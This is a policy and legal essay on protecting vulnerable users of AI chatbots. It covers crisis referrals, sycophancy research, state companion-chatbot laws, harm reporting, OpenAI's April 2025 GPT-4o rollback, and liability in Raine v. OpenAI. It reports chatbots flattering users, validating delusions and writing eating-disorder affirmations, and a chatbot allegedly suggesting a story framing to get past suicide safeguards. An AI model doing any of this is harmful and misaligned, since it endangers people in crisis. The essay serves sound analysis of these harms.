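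Even a correct referral often achieves little. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied users of the support app Koko whose posts suggested a crisis. Only about a fifth said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested, and a common reason for reluctance was that they "just want to chat". A short automated exchange about what was holding them back raised reported use of crisis services by 23%. Fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up, so the effect is uncertain, but such an exchange takes little effort to add.

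A developer can also hand the conversation to a person. OCAD University's guidance recommends a way to bypass the automated system for anyone it serves badly. The guidance warns that reviewers need enough knowledge to judge unusual cases and that their attention fades when errors are rare. As one remedy, it suggests mixing in invented cases with known answers to see whether reviewers catch them.

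Handover is hard to offer widely because it requires so many staff. Spending ten minutes on each of the 13.6 million weekly flags in the earlier ChatGPT example would take about 57,000 full-time staff. With the answer rates assumed above, about 8,000 would be enough if a check-in came first and only people who answered yes were handed over to staff.

### Relatives and trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone a user names in advance for the product to alert in an emergency. The idea resembles a safety plan, in which a suicidal patient lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 patients at American emergency departments. Over six months, 3.0% of those who received a safety plan and follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The study was not randomised, and trained staff made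 the plans and the calls, so an automatic text message to a friend may achieve much less.

Letting users choose a contact while they are well gives them control over who hears about a crisis. It does not help people who have nobody to name, and people who hide suicidal thoughts from everyone may decline to name anybody.

Parental controls do not depend on the teenager's willingness, but if an alert fails, as ChatGPT's reportedly did, parents may assume their child is safe because they heard nothing. An alert can also endanger a child if the parent is the source of the problem, so a system needs another way to get the child help.

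### Less agreeable models

A model that challenges mistaken beliefs could protect people like Allan Brooks without having to identify them. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering replies left people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it.

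Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better and trusted them more, so a company that trains its models on user ratings will tend to remove this protection without meaning to. The experiments concerned ordinary quarrels, and contradicting a delusion may have different effects. Clinicians disagree about how directly a chatbot should contradict one.

### The objection that protections patronise

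Others have long restricted disabled people's lives for their own good. In 1972 Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, used the phrase "the dignity of risk" for what they lose as a result. Other adults are allowed to fall in love unwisely or stay up all night talking, and a rule that stops only people with a diagnosis from doing so treats them as children.

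Such rules can also take away useful help. In *"It's the only thing I can trust"* (Jang et al., 2024), 11 autistic workers asked for advice about communicating at work and strongly preferred a chatbot to a person posing as one. A specialist who supports autistic job-seekers thought some of the chatbot's advice was questionable. A developer could reasonably improve the advice, but blocking autistic users would deprive them of help they had chosen.

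It is less clear how much companions help with loneliness. *Tool or Companion?* cites surveys that associate attachment to chatbots with feeling less lonely and with freedom from judgment, but controlled comparisons are less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people took part for 21 days, and Replika had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which first-year students became less lonely after being paired with a random fellow student, but not after texting a chatbot built to be an ideal friend.

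Those averages could still combine large benefits for some people with harm to others. A housebound person may have no fellow student to text. OCAD University's guidance recommends comparing the access people would actually have with and without an AI system, which is a fairer test than comparing a chatbot with ideal human company.

Broad rules can cover tools that disabled people need. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an early draft of a state chatbot bill would cover accessibility applications. The council lobbies for employers, who want fewer rules, but its objection still deserves an answer. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a later version of the bill, exempts research and technical assistance tools only if they cannot respond on other topics.

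The objection is weakest against honesty, because users who are told that a chatbot is a machine can still carry on, and can better decide whether they want to. It applies most strongly to excluding people by diagnosis, which restricts some who are in no danger and gives others a reason to hide their condition.

Users can resolve some of the remaining conflicts by choosing protections in advance. Someone with bipolar disorder might set a nightly time limit that takes two days to remove, so that they cannot remove it immediately during a manic episode. When a company imposes a restriction, it should explain why and let the user appeal to a person. Disabled people should also help to set C, because they know the harm a needless restriction can do.

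### When companies took companions away

In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role play from the app. Many users said their companion's personality had vanished overnight, and moderators of a user forum posted suicide-prevention resources. In March, Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before the change. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that users' reactions to the removal resembled mourning.

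The companion app Soulmate shut down later that year. Banks (2024) found in *Deletion, Departure, Death* that users' reactions ranged from indifference to deep grief, and that some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

OpenAI met similar resistance in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, a notably agreeable model, with GPT-5. It brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, including many of those most attached to it.

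Character.AI moved more gradually when it barred under-18s from open-ended chat. It announced the change in October 2025, first limited their chats to two hours a day, and ended them by 25 November. Notice gives people time to say goodbye and find other support, but once they leave, the company cannot easily tell whether they found that support or moved to an app with weaker protections.

These cases show that withdrawing a dangerous product can hurt the same people the withdrawal is meant to protect, so its benefit is smaller than the harm the product was causing. They don't show that a company must keep such a product running. A company can reduce the damage from withdrawal by giving notice, letting users keep their conversations, and having people available to help during the change.

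### What state laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general-purpose ones. Operators must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

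SB 243 adds duties towards users the operator knows are minors. The operator must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

California replaced the duties towards minors in September 2026 with Adam's Law. Operators must now prepare either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the children's protections, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. A user's own statement of age will probably not be enough. The full text, on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires these settings for children, which only a parent can change:

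- no memory of past conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 or over
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a session and two hours a day

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks or flattering the child excessively. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent, unless that could seriously endanger the child, or offer a direct connection to a crisis line. By 2028 the operator must have tested its safety controls with representative samples of children and parents.

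The old duties towards minors end when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new ones don't start until 1 July, which appears to leave a gap.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows how the details differ among three of the states. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (ETO AGORA) describes New York's original law, and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports on the one the governor signed in October.

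| Law | Protection for adults | Extra protection for minors | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | Notice at the start and every three hours; measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human | Notice every hour | January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Notice if a reasonable person would think it human; further help, based on clinical practice, for users who remain suicidal after a referral | Break reminder every three hours | January 2027 |
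| New York, 2025 | Notices that the chatbot is not human; suicide protocol | None | Already in force |
| New York, 2026 | The minors' protections, until the operator establishes that the user is an adult | Ban on 12 features, including flattery and claims to be human | January 2027 |

One of New York's new bans could make minors less safe. It prohibits using information about a minor's health from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from taking into account that a teenager had been suicidal the previous day. It could also make a disabled teenager explain her impairment again in every session. California's ban on memory avoids both problems by exempting information needed for a child's safety or preferences.

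Most of these laws require companies to have a protocol but set no standard for how well it must work. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that compliance is therefore not evidence of safety. They want independent tests using simulated crises, explicit thresholds for failure, and new tests after every major update. Adam's Law partly meets these demands by requiring risk assessments and independent audits, but only for children.

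Adults with cognitive impairment get much less from these laws. SB 243's test is whether a reasonable person would be misled, so a notice that most people understand may satisfy the law even if a confused man does not understand it. Wongbandue's state, New Jersey, is not among the twelve. Washington's law would address the false answers he received, whatever his age. New York's new ban on claims to be human would protect him only until he proved his age, which was 76.

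## Learning from harm after release

Any product's protections will miss some people, and the developer often learns who they are only after one of them is harmed. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A week-long test with 3,000 people would have about a 3% chance of including even one such user, but if the chatbot had 1.2 billion weekly users, it would seriously harm 12,000 of them each week. Tests also rarely reproduce some conditions of real use, such as months of conversation with someone who lives alone.

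A developer can learn from this harm only if somebody records it. Ordinary complaint handling often misses it because the process is designed to find faults, and the system is working to specification.

### How a complaint about harm disappears

In ordinary software support, a support worker compares what the product did with its specification. If they differ, the worker sends engineers a bug report. If they match, the worker closes the complaint, often labelling it "works as designed". This process suits a complaint about a misplaced button, but it discards every report of a functional insufficiency, because the product did what was specified.

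Suppose a woman complains that her brother, who has bipolar disorder, stopped taking lithium after a companion chatbot praised his new energy and told him to trust himself. He is now in hospital. The chatbot's rules allow encouragement and forbid only direct medical instructions, and the transcript contains no such instructions. The worker handling the complaint closes it as "tone, no violation". When another family writes a month later, nobody connects the two cases.

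US rules for medical devices avoid this mistake by separating harm from malfunction. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. But a manufacturer must also report a death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to, including through inadequate design or user error. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains that user errors often reflect problems with a device's labelling or design. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reached a similar view of devices used with children. Most of their example cases involved a weakness in the device combined with the circumstances of its use, rather than a single fault.

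A chatbot developer could handle complaints in the same spirit:

1. Record what happened to the person before checking whether the chatbot followed its rules. Here the entry is "stopped lithium, now in hospital", and the severity grade should depend on that alone.
2. Record the user's state and circumstances, and which of them the chatbot knew about. The sister may know that her brother had not slept for three nights, even if he never typed it.
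3. Look for similar cases by situation, such as "encouraged someone to stop a treatment". A search for "lithium" would miss a person with epilepsy who stopped taking a different drug. The search should include closed complaints and messages of thanks.
4. Decide whether the specification is wrong. If the rules allowed the reply, someone other than their author should decide whether to change them. If the rules forbade it, find out why the tests missed it.
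5. Add the case to the tests without identifying details, and vary the drug, the illness and how early the user mentions it. Include a user whose doctor has told them to stop the drug, so that the fix does not deprive that person of help.
6. Set a trigger for restricting or withdrawing the feature, and name the person who can order it.

A credible report of a death should trigger an immediate review. For less severe harm, the developer can use the usual number of reports to calculate how many should trigger a review. If similar reports arrive at an average of 0.5 a month, the chance of three or more in one month is 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2), or about 1.4%. A threshold of three reports in a month would therefore cause a false alarm about once every six years. The developer should choose the threshold before release, because afterwards it will be weighing a few reports against millions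 of satisfied users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies and rewarding the ones that score well on several measures. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

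| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI went ahead with the release because of positive signals from the trial, and later called this the wrong decision. Its safety tests covered questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

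A larger trial would not have solved the problem, because people with signs of psychosis or mania would still have been too few to move the average. Many of them might also have given a thumbs-up to a chatbot that confirmed their beliefs, so recruiting more of them could have raised the model's score.

Journalists give a harsher account of the decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled them when the trial showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI's own account mentions that users liked the model, but not that they returned to it. Better measurements can help prevent similar harm when a company has misread user satisfaction, but a company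 that rewards return visits needs to change its goal.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. It changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them. The test exposed a danger that the trial ratings had not. Much of the public discussion, however, treated the problem as an irritation. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model "too sycophantic and annoying".

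OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so under the complaint procedure the specification was right and the tests were incomplete. Having a written principle probably made the fault easier to recognise, because staff could show that the model had violated it. Anyone checking the chatbot that invited Wongbandue to New York had no such rule to cite.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a release even when the ratings looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer an early trial to volunteers, and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

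These changes might well have stopped the April update, since some expert testers had noticed that something was wrong. The changes are less likely to catch harm that testers would not experience themselves. Volunteers for an early trial will rarely include people in crisis, and OpenAI's post does not commit the company to testing with such people or to handling complaints differently. Two days of monitoring is also too short to detect a delusion that develops over weeks.

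### What the rollback left in place

Some of the harm came before the April update. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining mysteries of the universe, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation. These emails were among the first signs of trouble, but a support team would probably have filed them as praise. Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, killed himself on 11 April, two weeks before the update.

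Harm also continued after the rollback. Allan Brooks's three-week spiral happened in May, when ChatGPT was again running an earlier version of GPT-4o. In the later tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in about half of its replies.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not show how much harm the April update caused, and some of the people might have become ill anyway. But together with the dates above, they suggest that the update worsened a problem GPT-4o already had. The previous version was therefore a poor standard of safety, and restoring it reversed the change most users had noticed but left a model that could still endanger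 some of them.

OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Assumptions about how a product will be used can go out of date in this way even if the developer never changes the product.

### Who does not complain

Complaints can miss some of the people an AI system harms. Users who have died cannot complain, someone with dementia may not remember the conversation, and someone in a delusion may be grateful for it. Isolated people often have nobody to complain for them.

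Differences in how often users complain distort the developer's priorities. Suppose an update annoys 10,000 users, of whom 5% complain, and seriously harms 500, of whom 0.4% complain. The company receives 500 complaints about annoyance and 2 about serious harm, a ratio of 250 to 1, even though the update annoyed only 20 times as many users as it seriously harmed.

Other sources can fill some of the gap, though each has its own bias.

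| Source | What it adds | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Families | Changes at home and what happened afterwards | People who live alone or hide their chats; grief can make one cause seem like the whole explanation |
| Clinicians | Diagnosis and medical history | People who never seek treatment; patients whose doctors do not ask about chatbots |
| Helplines | Crises in progress, including those that end safely | People who will not call; details that staff must keep confidential |
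| Researchers | Systematic study of whole conversations | People who do not share their conversations |
| Courts | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Cases that no lawyer will take; records that a settlement keeps private |
| Company logs | What the user and the chatbot wrote | Events away from the screen; anything the company does not search for |

Interpreting clinical reports of harm requires knowing which patients the clinic usually sees. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This suggests a special vulnerability only if first episodes are less common among the centre's psychosis patients overall. If 20% of all its psychosis patients were in a first episode, first episodes would be about three times as common among the AI cases, but if 60% were,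 there would be almost no difference. Either way, many of those affected may have had no diagnosis to disclose to a chatbot.

Users' own accounts have a different bias, because people can describe a belief as a delusion only after they have recognised it as one. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* features ChatGPT users describing their delusions, so it leaves out people who still believe theirs. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports an analysis that found chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. Like any study that starts with people who are already delusional, this analysis cannot establish how often chatbots cause delusions.

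Company logs come closest to a complete record, but someone has to read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. Logs also don't show whether a user who stops writing has recovered, moved to another app or died.

Comparing two sources can give a rough estimate of how many cases both have missed. Suppose families report 40 cases and clinicians report 30, with 6 on both lists. The clinicians found 6 of the families' 40 cases, or 15%. If they also found 15% of all cases, the total is 30 ÷ 0.15 = 200, of which 136 are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. It assumes the lists are independent, but families who report harm are probably also more likely to take a relative to a doctor. That makes the overlap too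 large and the estimate too low.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

A rate of harm depends on how many people were exposed as well as how many were harmed, so the choice of whom to count as exposed can change it greatly. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The New York Times found about 50 crises, or one per 10 million users. If 0.07% of those users showed signs of psychosis or mania, the group most exposed to this danger numbered 350,000, and the same 50 cases give a rate of one in 7,000, about 1,400 times higher. Neither figure is the real risk, since the journalists could not have found every case.

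Incident counts are just as unreliable for comparing products. A chatbot with 50 reported incidents and 500 million users has one per 10 million users. A companion app with 5 incidents and 5 million users has one per million, ten times the rate. Publicity can also increase reports even if the harm hasn't changed.

Some chatbot users will die by suicide for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people die by suicide each year. At the world's average rate, about 105,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. An investigator therefore needs evidence from the conversation, such as a reply that encouraged a suicide plan, and not just proof that the person had an account.

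Developers could make it possible to calculate rates of harm by publishing how many people used a feature, for how long, and how many of them showed signs of being at risk.

### Device reports, incident databases and state laws

Medical device reporting is the most developed of the existing systems. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer has 30 days to report after learning, "from any source", that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The period starts when any employee becomes aware of a reportable event. The manufacturer must also investigate each event. Filing a report is not an admission of fault.

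These rules mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots, because their makers do not market them for diagnosis or treatment. The rules would also exclude some psychological harm. An injury counts as serious only if it is life-threatening, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent such damage, so Brooks's three weeks of delusion would probably not qualify.

Even this system cannot show how often devices cause harm. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. But its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that many events go unreported, that the cause of a reported event may not have been verified, and that the agency does not know how often people use each device. The FDA began moving its reports to a new system in 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the move does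 not change manufacturers' reporting duties.

AI incident databases are not backed by a comparable duty to report. The OECD's monitor draws on news stories, and the non-profit AI Incident Database relies on public submissions and published reports. Both make individual cases easy to find, but a death that no journalist covers will probably not appear. They can also repeat errors in emphasis, as the OECD did when it said that a chatbot "directly" led to Wongbandue's death.

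California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require reports of some AI incidents. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Medical devices | AI incident databases | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals | Nobody | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models |
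| Usual deadline | 30 days for manufacturers | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| One death after a chatbot behaved as intended | Reportable, if the chatbot were a device | Included if someone publicises it | Almost certainly not reportable | Almost certainly not reportable |
| What the public can see | Individual reports, with some details removed | Individual entries | Annual report, first due in January 2027 | Annual report, from 2028 |

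The two state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

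LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* emphasises the high threshold for catastrophic risk, about fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. One injured person is enough when the cause is stolen weights or loss of control, but a chatbot that behaves as its developer intended fits neither case. OpenAI could also have argued that it never lost control of the April update, because it withdrew the model within days.

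Even a large number of suicides might not count as a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. Suicides after separate conversations would probably be separate incidents. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime. The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, and do not include assisting a suicide. Companion apps that pay to use another company's model may fall outside both laws, because the duty to report applies to companies that train the largest models.

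Legislators had reason to set the threshold high, since they wrote these laws to give early warning of catastrophes, and thousands of reports about individual users could make those warnings hard to spot. A separate duty modelled on the device rules would suit individual harm better. It could cover any death or serious injury that a conversation may have contributed to, whether or not the chatbot broke a rule.

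Outsiders would learn little from the current reports. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and New York's law has a similar exemption. Members of the public may submit reports in both states, but they must explain on the form why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a daughter whose father died after a chatbot invited him to visit would have no good reason to give.

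## Does "it functioned as designed" excuse the maker?

A company can ignore a complaint, but it has to answer a lawsuit. One possible answer is that the product did what the company built it to do. This **functioning-as-designed defence** combines five claims:

- The product met its specification.
- The maker never intended the use, or had forbidden it.
- The user was unusually vulnerable.
- Nobody could have foreseen the harm.
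- The benefit to other people outweighs it.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, and different law applies to each. Most lawsuits against chatbot makers are in the United States, and the largest group is in California, so California law matters most.

### The product met its specification

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that many courts follow, defines them roughly like this:

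| Kind of defect | What the injured person has to show | Does meeting the specification answer the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The unit departed from its intended design | Yes |
| **Design defect** | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | No |
| Failure to warn | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them | No |

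In a manufacturing case, the court compares one unit with the blueprint, so an air bag with a badly sewn seam fails. In a design case, the court compares the blueprint with a better one. This second test applies to the original air bags, which killed children while working exactly as designed. A company that says its product functioned as designed therefore concedes part of a design claim, because it rules out a faulty unit as the cause.

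Chatbot plaintiffs have noticed this. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists claims for design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, but none for a manufacturing defect. (Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless.)

Chatbots blur the line between design defects and manufacturing defects a little. Everyone using a given version gets the same model, but its replies are partly random, and a reply that breaks the developer's rules resembles a bad unit from a good production line. A developer whose chatbot gives such a reply cannot claim that the product functioned as designed. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so some dangerous replies were probably not what it intended.

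California courts judge product designs by two tests, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

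The consumer-expectation test can leave out the same people a safety test does, because an "ordinary consumer" might have seen through Billie's invitation. But an ordinary consumer might also be shocked that a chatbot would give a confused man an address and a door code, so the test does not necessarily favour the maker.

Meeting an outside standard helps a maker more than meeting its own, but it is rarely a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Under the *Restatement*, compliance with a safety regulation is evidence that a design is sound but does not prove it.

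The main exception is a federal rule that overrides state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had a driver's air bag, because the federal rule had deliberately let carmakers choose between several kinds of restraint. No comparable federal standard governs how chatbots treat vulnerable users. The duties in California's companion chatbot law expressly add to those under other laws, so an operator cannot rely on complying with that law alone.

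### The maker had forbidden the use

Ray Barker, the plaintiff in the 1978 case, was an inexperienced stand-in operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its "intended use". The Supreme Court called this a mistake, because a maker must also consider uses it can reasonably foresee.

A maker can be liable even when the product was used foolishly. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court let a jury's verdict for the friend stand. The maker needed to foresee only that its flammable cologne might come near a flame, not that someone would pour it on a candle.

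Forbidding a use in the terms of service may help the claimant, because it shows that the company had thought of that use. A ban is a better defence when the company also enforces it. The law is broader here than ISO 21448, which covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate abuse.

Misuse can still reduce what the maker pays. If a jury sets damages at $5 million and finds the user 20% at fault, the maker owes $4 million. California compares a child's care with that of other children of the same age and experience, so a 14-year-old's lapse counts for less than an adult's.

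### The user was unusually vulnerable

Someone who wrongfully injures another person is liable for the full harm, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), an 11-year-old boy in a Wisconsin classroom lightly kicked a 14-year-old who had an earlier leg injury, and the older boy lost the use of his leg. The younger boy was liable for the whole injury, although the kick would barely have bruised a healthy leg.

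That rule determines how much a wrongdoer owes, but only after someone has proved a wrong. A maker whose design is reasonably safe has done nothing wrong, however fragile the user. A liable maker pays only for the harm its product added. If a man with bipolar disorder would have spent two weeks in hospital anyway, and a chatbot's encouragement extended his stay to ten, the maker owes him damages for the extra eight weeks.

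Under the *Restatement*, a maker has to warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it, and the more severe the reaction, the smaller that number can be. By this reasoning, suicidal users are not a rare exception for ChatGPT, because the possible harm is death and OpenAI's own estimates imply more than a million such users a week.

A warning will not help someone who cannot use it. Under the *Restatement*, a safer design takes priority over a warning when the maker can reasonably remove the danger.

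### Nobody could have foreseen the harm

In California, the test for failure to warn is whether the maker knew of the risk or could have learned of it from the best scientific knowledge of the time. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit, while related cases went ahead in state court. According to the Daily Journal, he explained that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

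OpenAI has a stronger argument when the harm depends on a user's private plans. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers the company's response to a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. That may be a good answer if the conversations contained no sign of a plan, but a company that has stored and scanned them has to show what was in them.

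Developers sometimes suggest that nobody can predict what a model will do. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Other people benefit

The risk-utility test compares a design with a feasible alternative, so a net benefit is not enough to pass it. The original air bags saved far more people than they killed, but the redesigned air bags killed far fewer children without significantly changing the risk for adults.

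An invented companion app shows the same calculation. It gives users 10 million units of benefit a year and seriously harms 50 people, at 20,000 units each, for a total harm of 1 million. The app is clearly worth having. Its developer considers two changes:

| Change | Benefit lost | Serious harms prevented | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit to being software whenever a user asks | 50,000 | 20 | 400,000 |
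| Send every unhappy conversation to a human reviewer | 900,000 | 10 | 200,000 |

The first change would prevent harm worth eight times its cost, so the app is defective without it, even though the app's total benefit is ten times its total harm. The second change would cost more than the harm it would prevent, so the developer can reasonably refuse to make it.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. No court has tested their account. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and that it went on to discuss suicide methods with him, help him plan his death and offer to write a suicide note. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that his death "was not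 a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the result of deliberate design.

The Raines say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 references Adam made to suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement first (Fortune, 2025).

The specification itself is in dispute. The Raines allege that OpenAI once told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, and in May 2024 replaced that rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation. If so, showing that ChatGPT followed its rules would support their case. OpenAI could fairly reply that a flat refusal can leave someone who has confided in nobody else with no one to talk to. But a model can stay in a conversation without helping to plan a death, and a court would have to ask whether OpenAI could reasonably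 have built such a model.

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It pleaded misuse and breach of its terms. According to Gizmodo, it said that Adam had used ChatGPT without a parent's permission, had used it for self-harm and had bypassed its safety measures. Carrier Management (2025) reports its other main points:

- A full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death.
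- He told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it.
- ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He wrote that he had reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company first gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and the court would decide what to make public.

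Misuse looks weak as a complete defence. Teenagers use ChatGPT without asking their parents, and suicidal people write about suicide, so both uses are easy to foresee. Bypassing a safeguard is a more serious form of misuse, but Hill (2025) reported in the New York Times article *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* that ChatGPT had given Adam the idea of saying that his questions were for a story. If a jury accepts that, it will probably assign him little of the blame.

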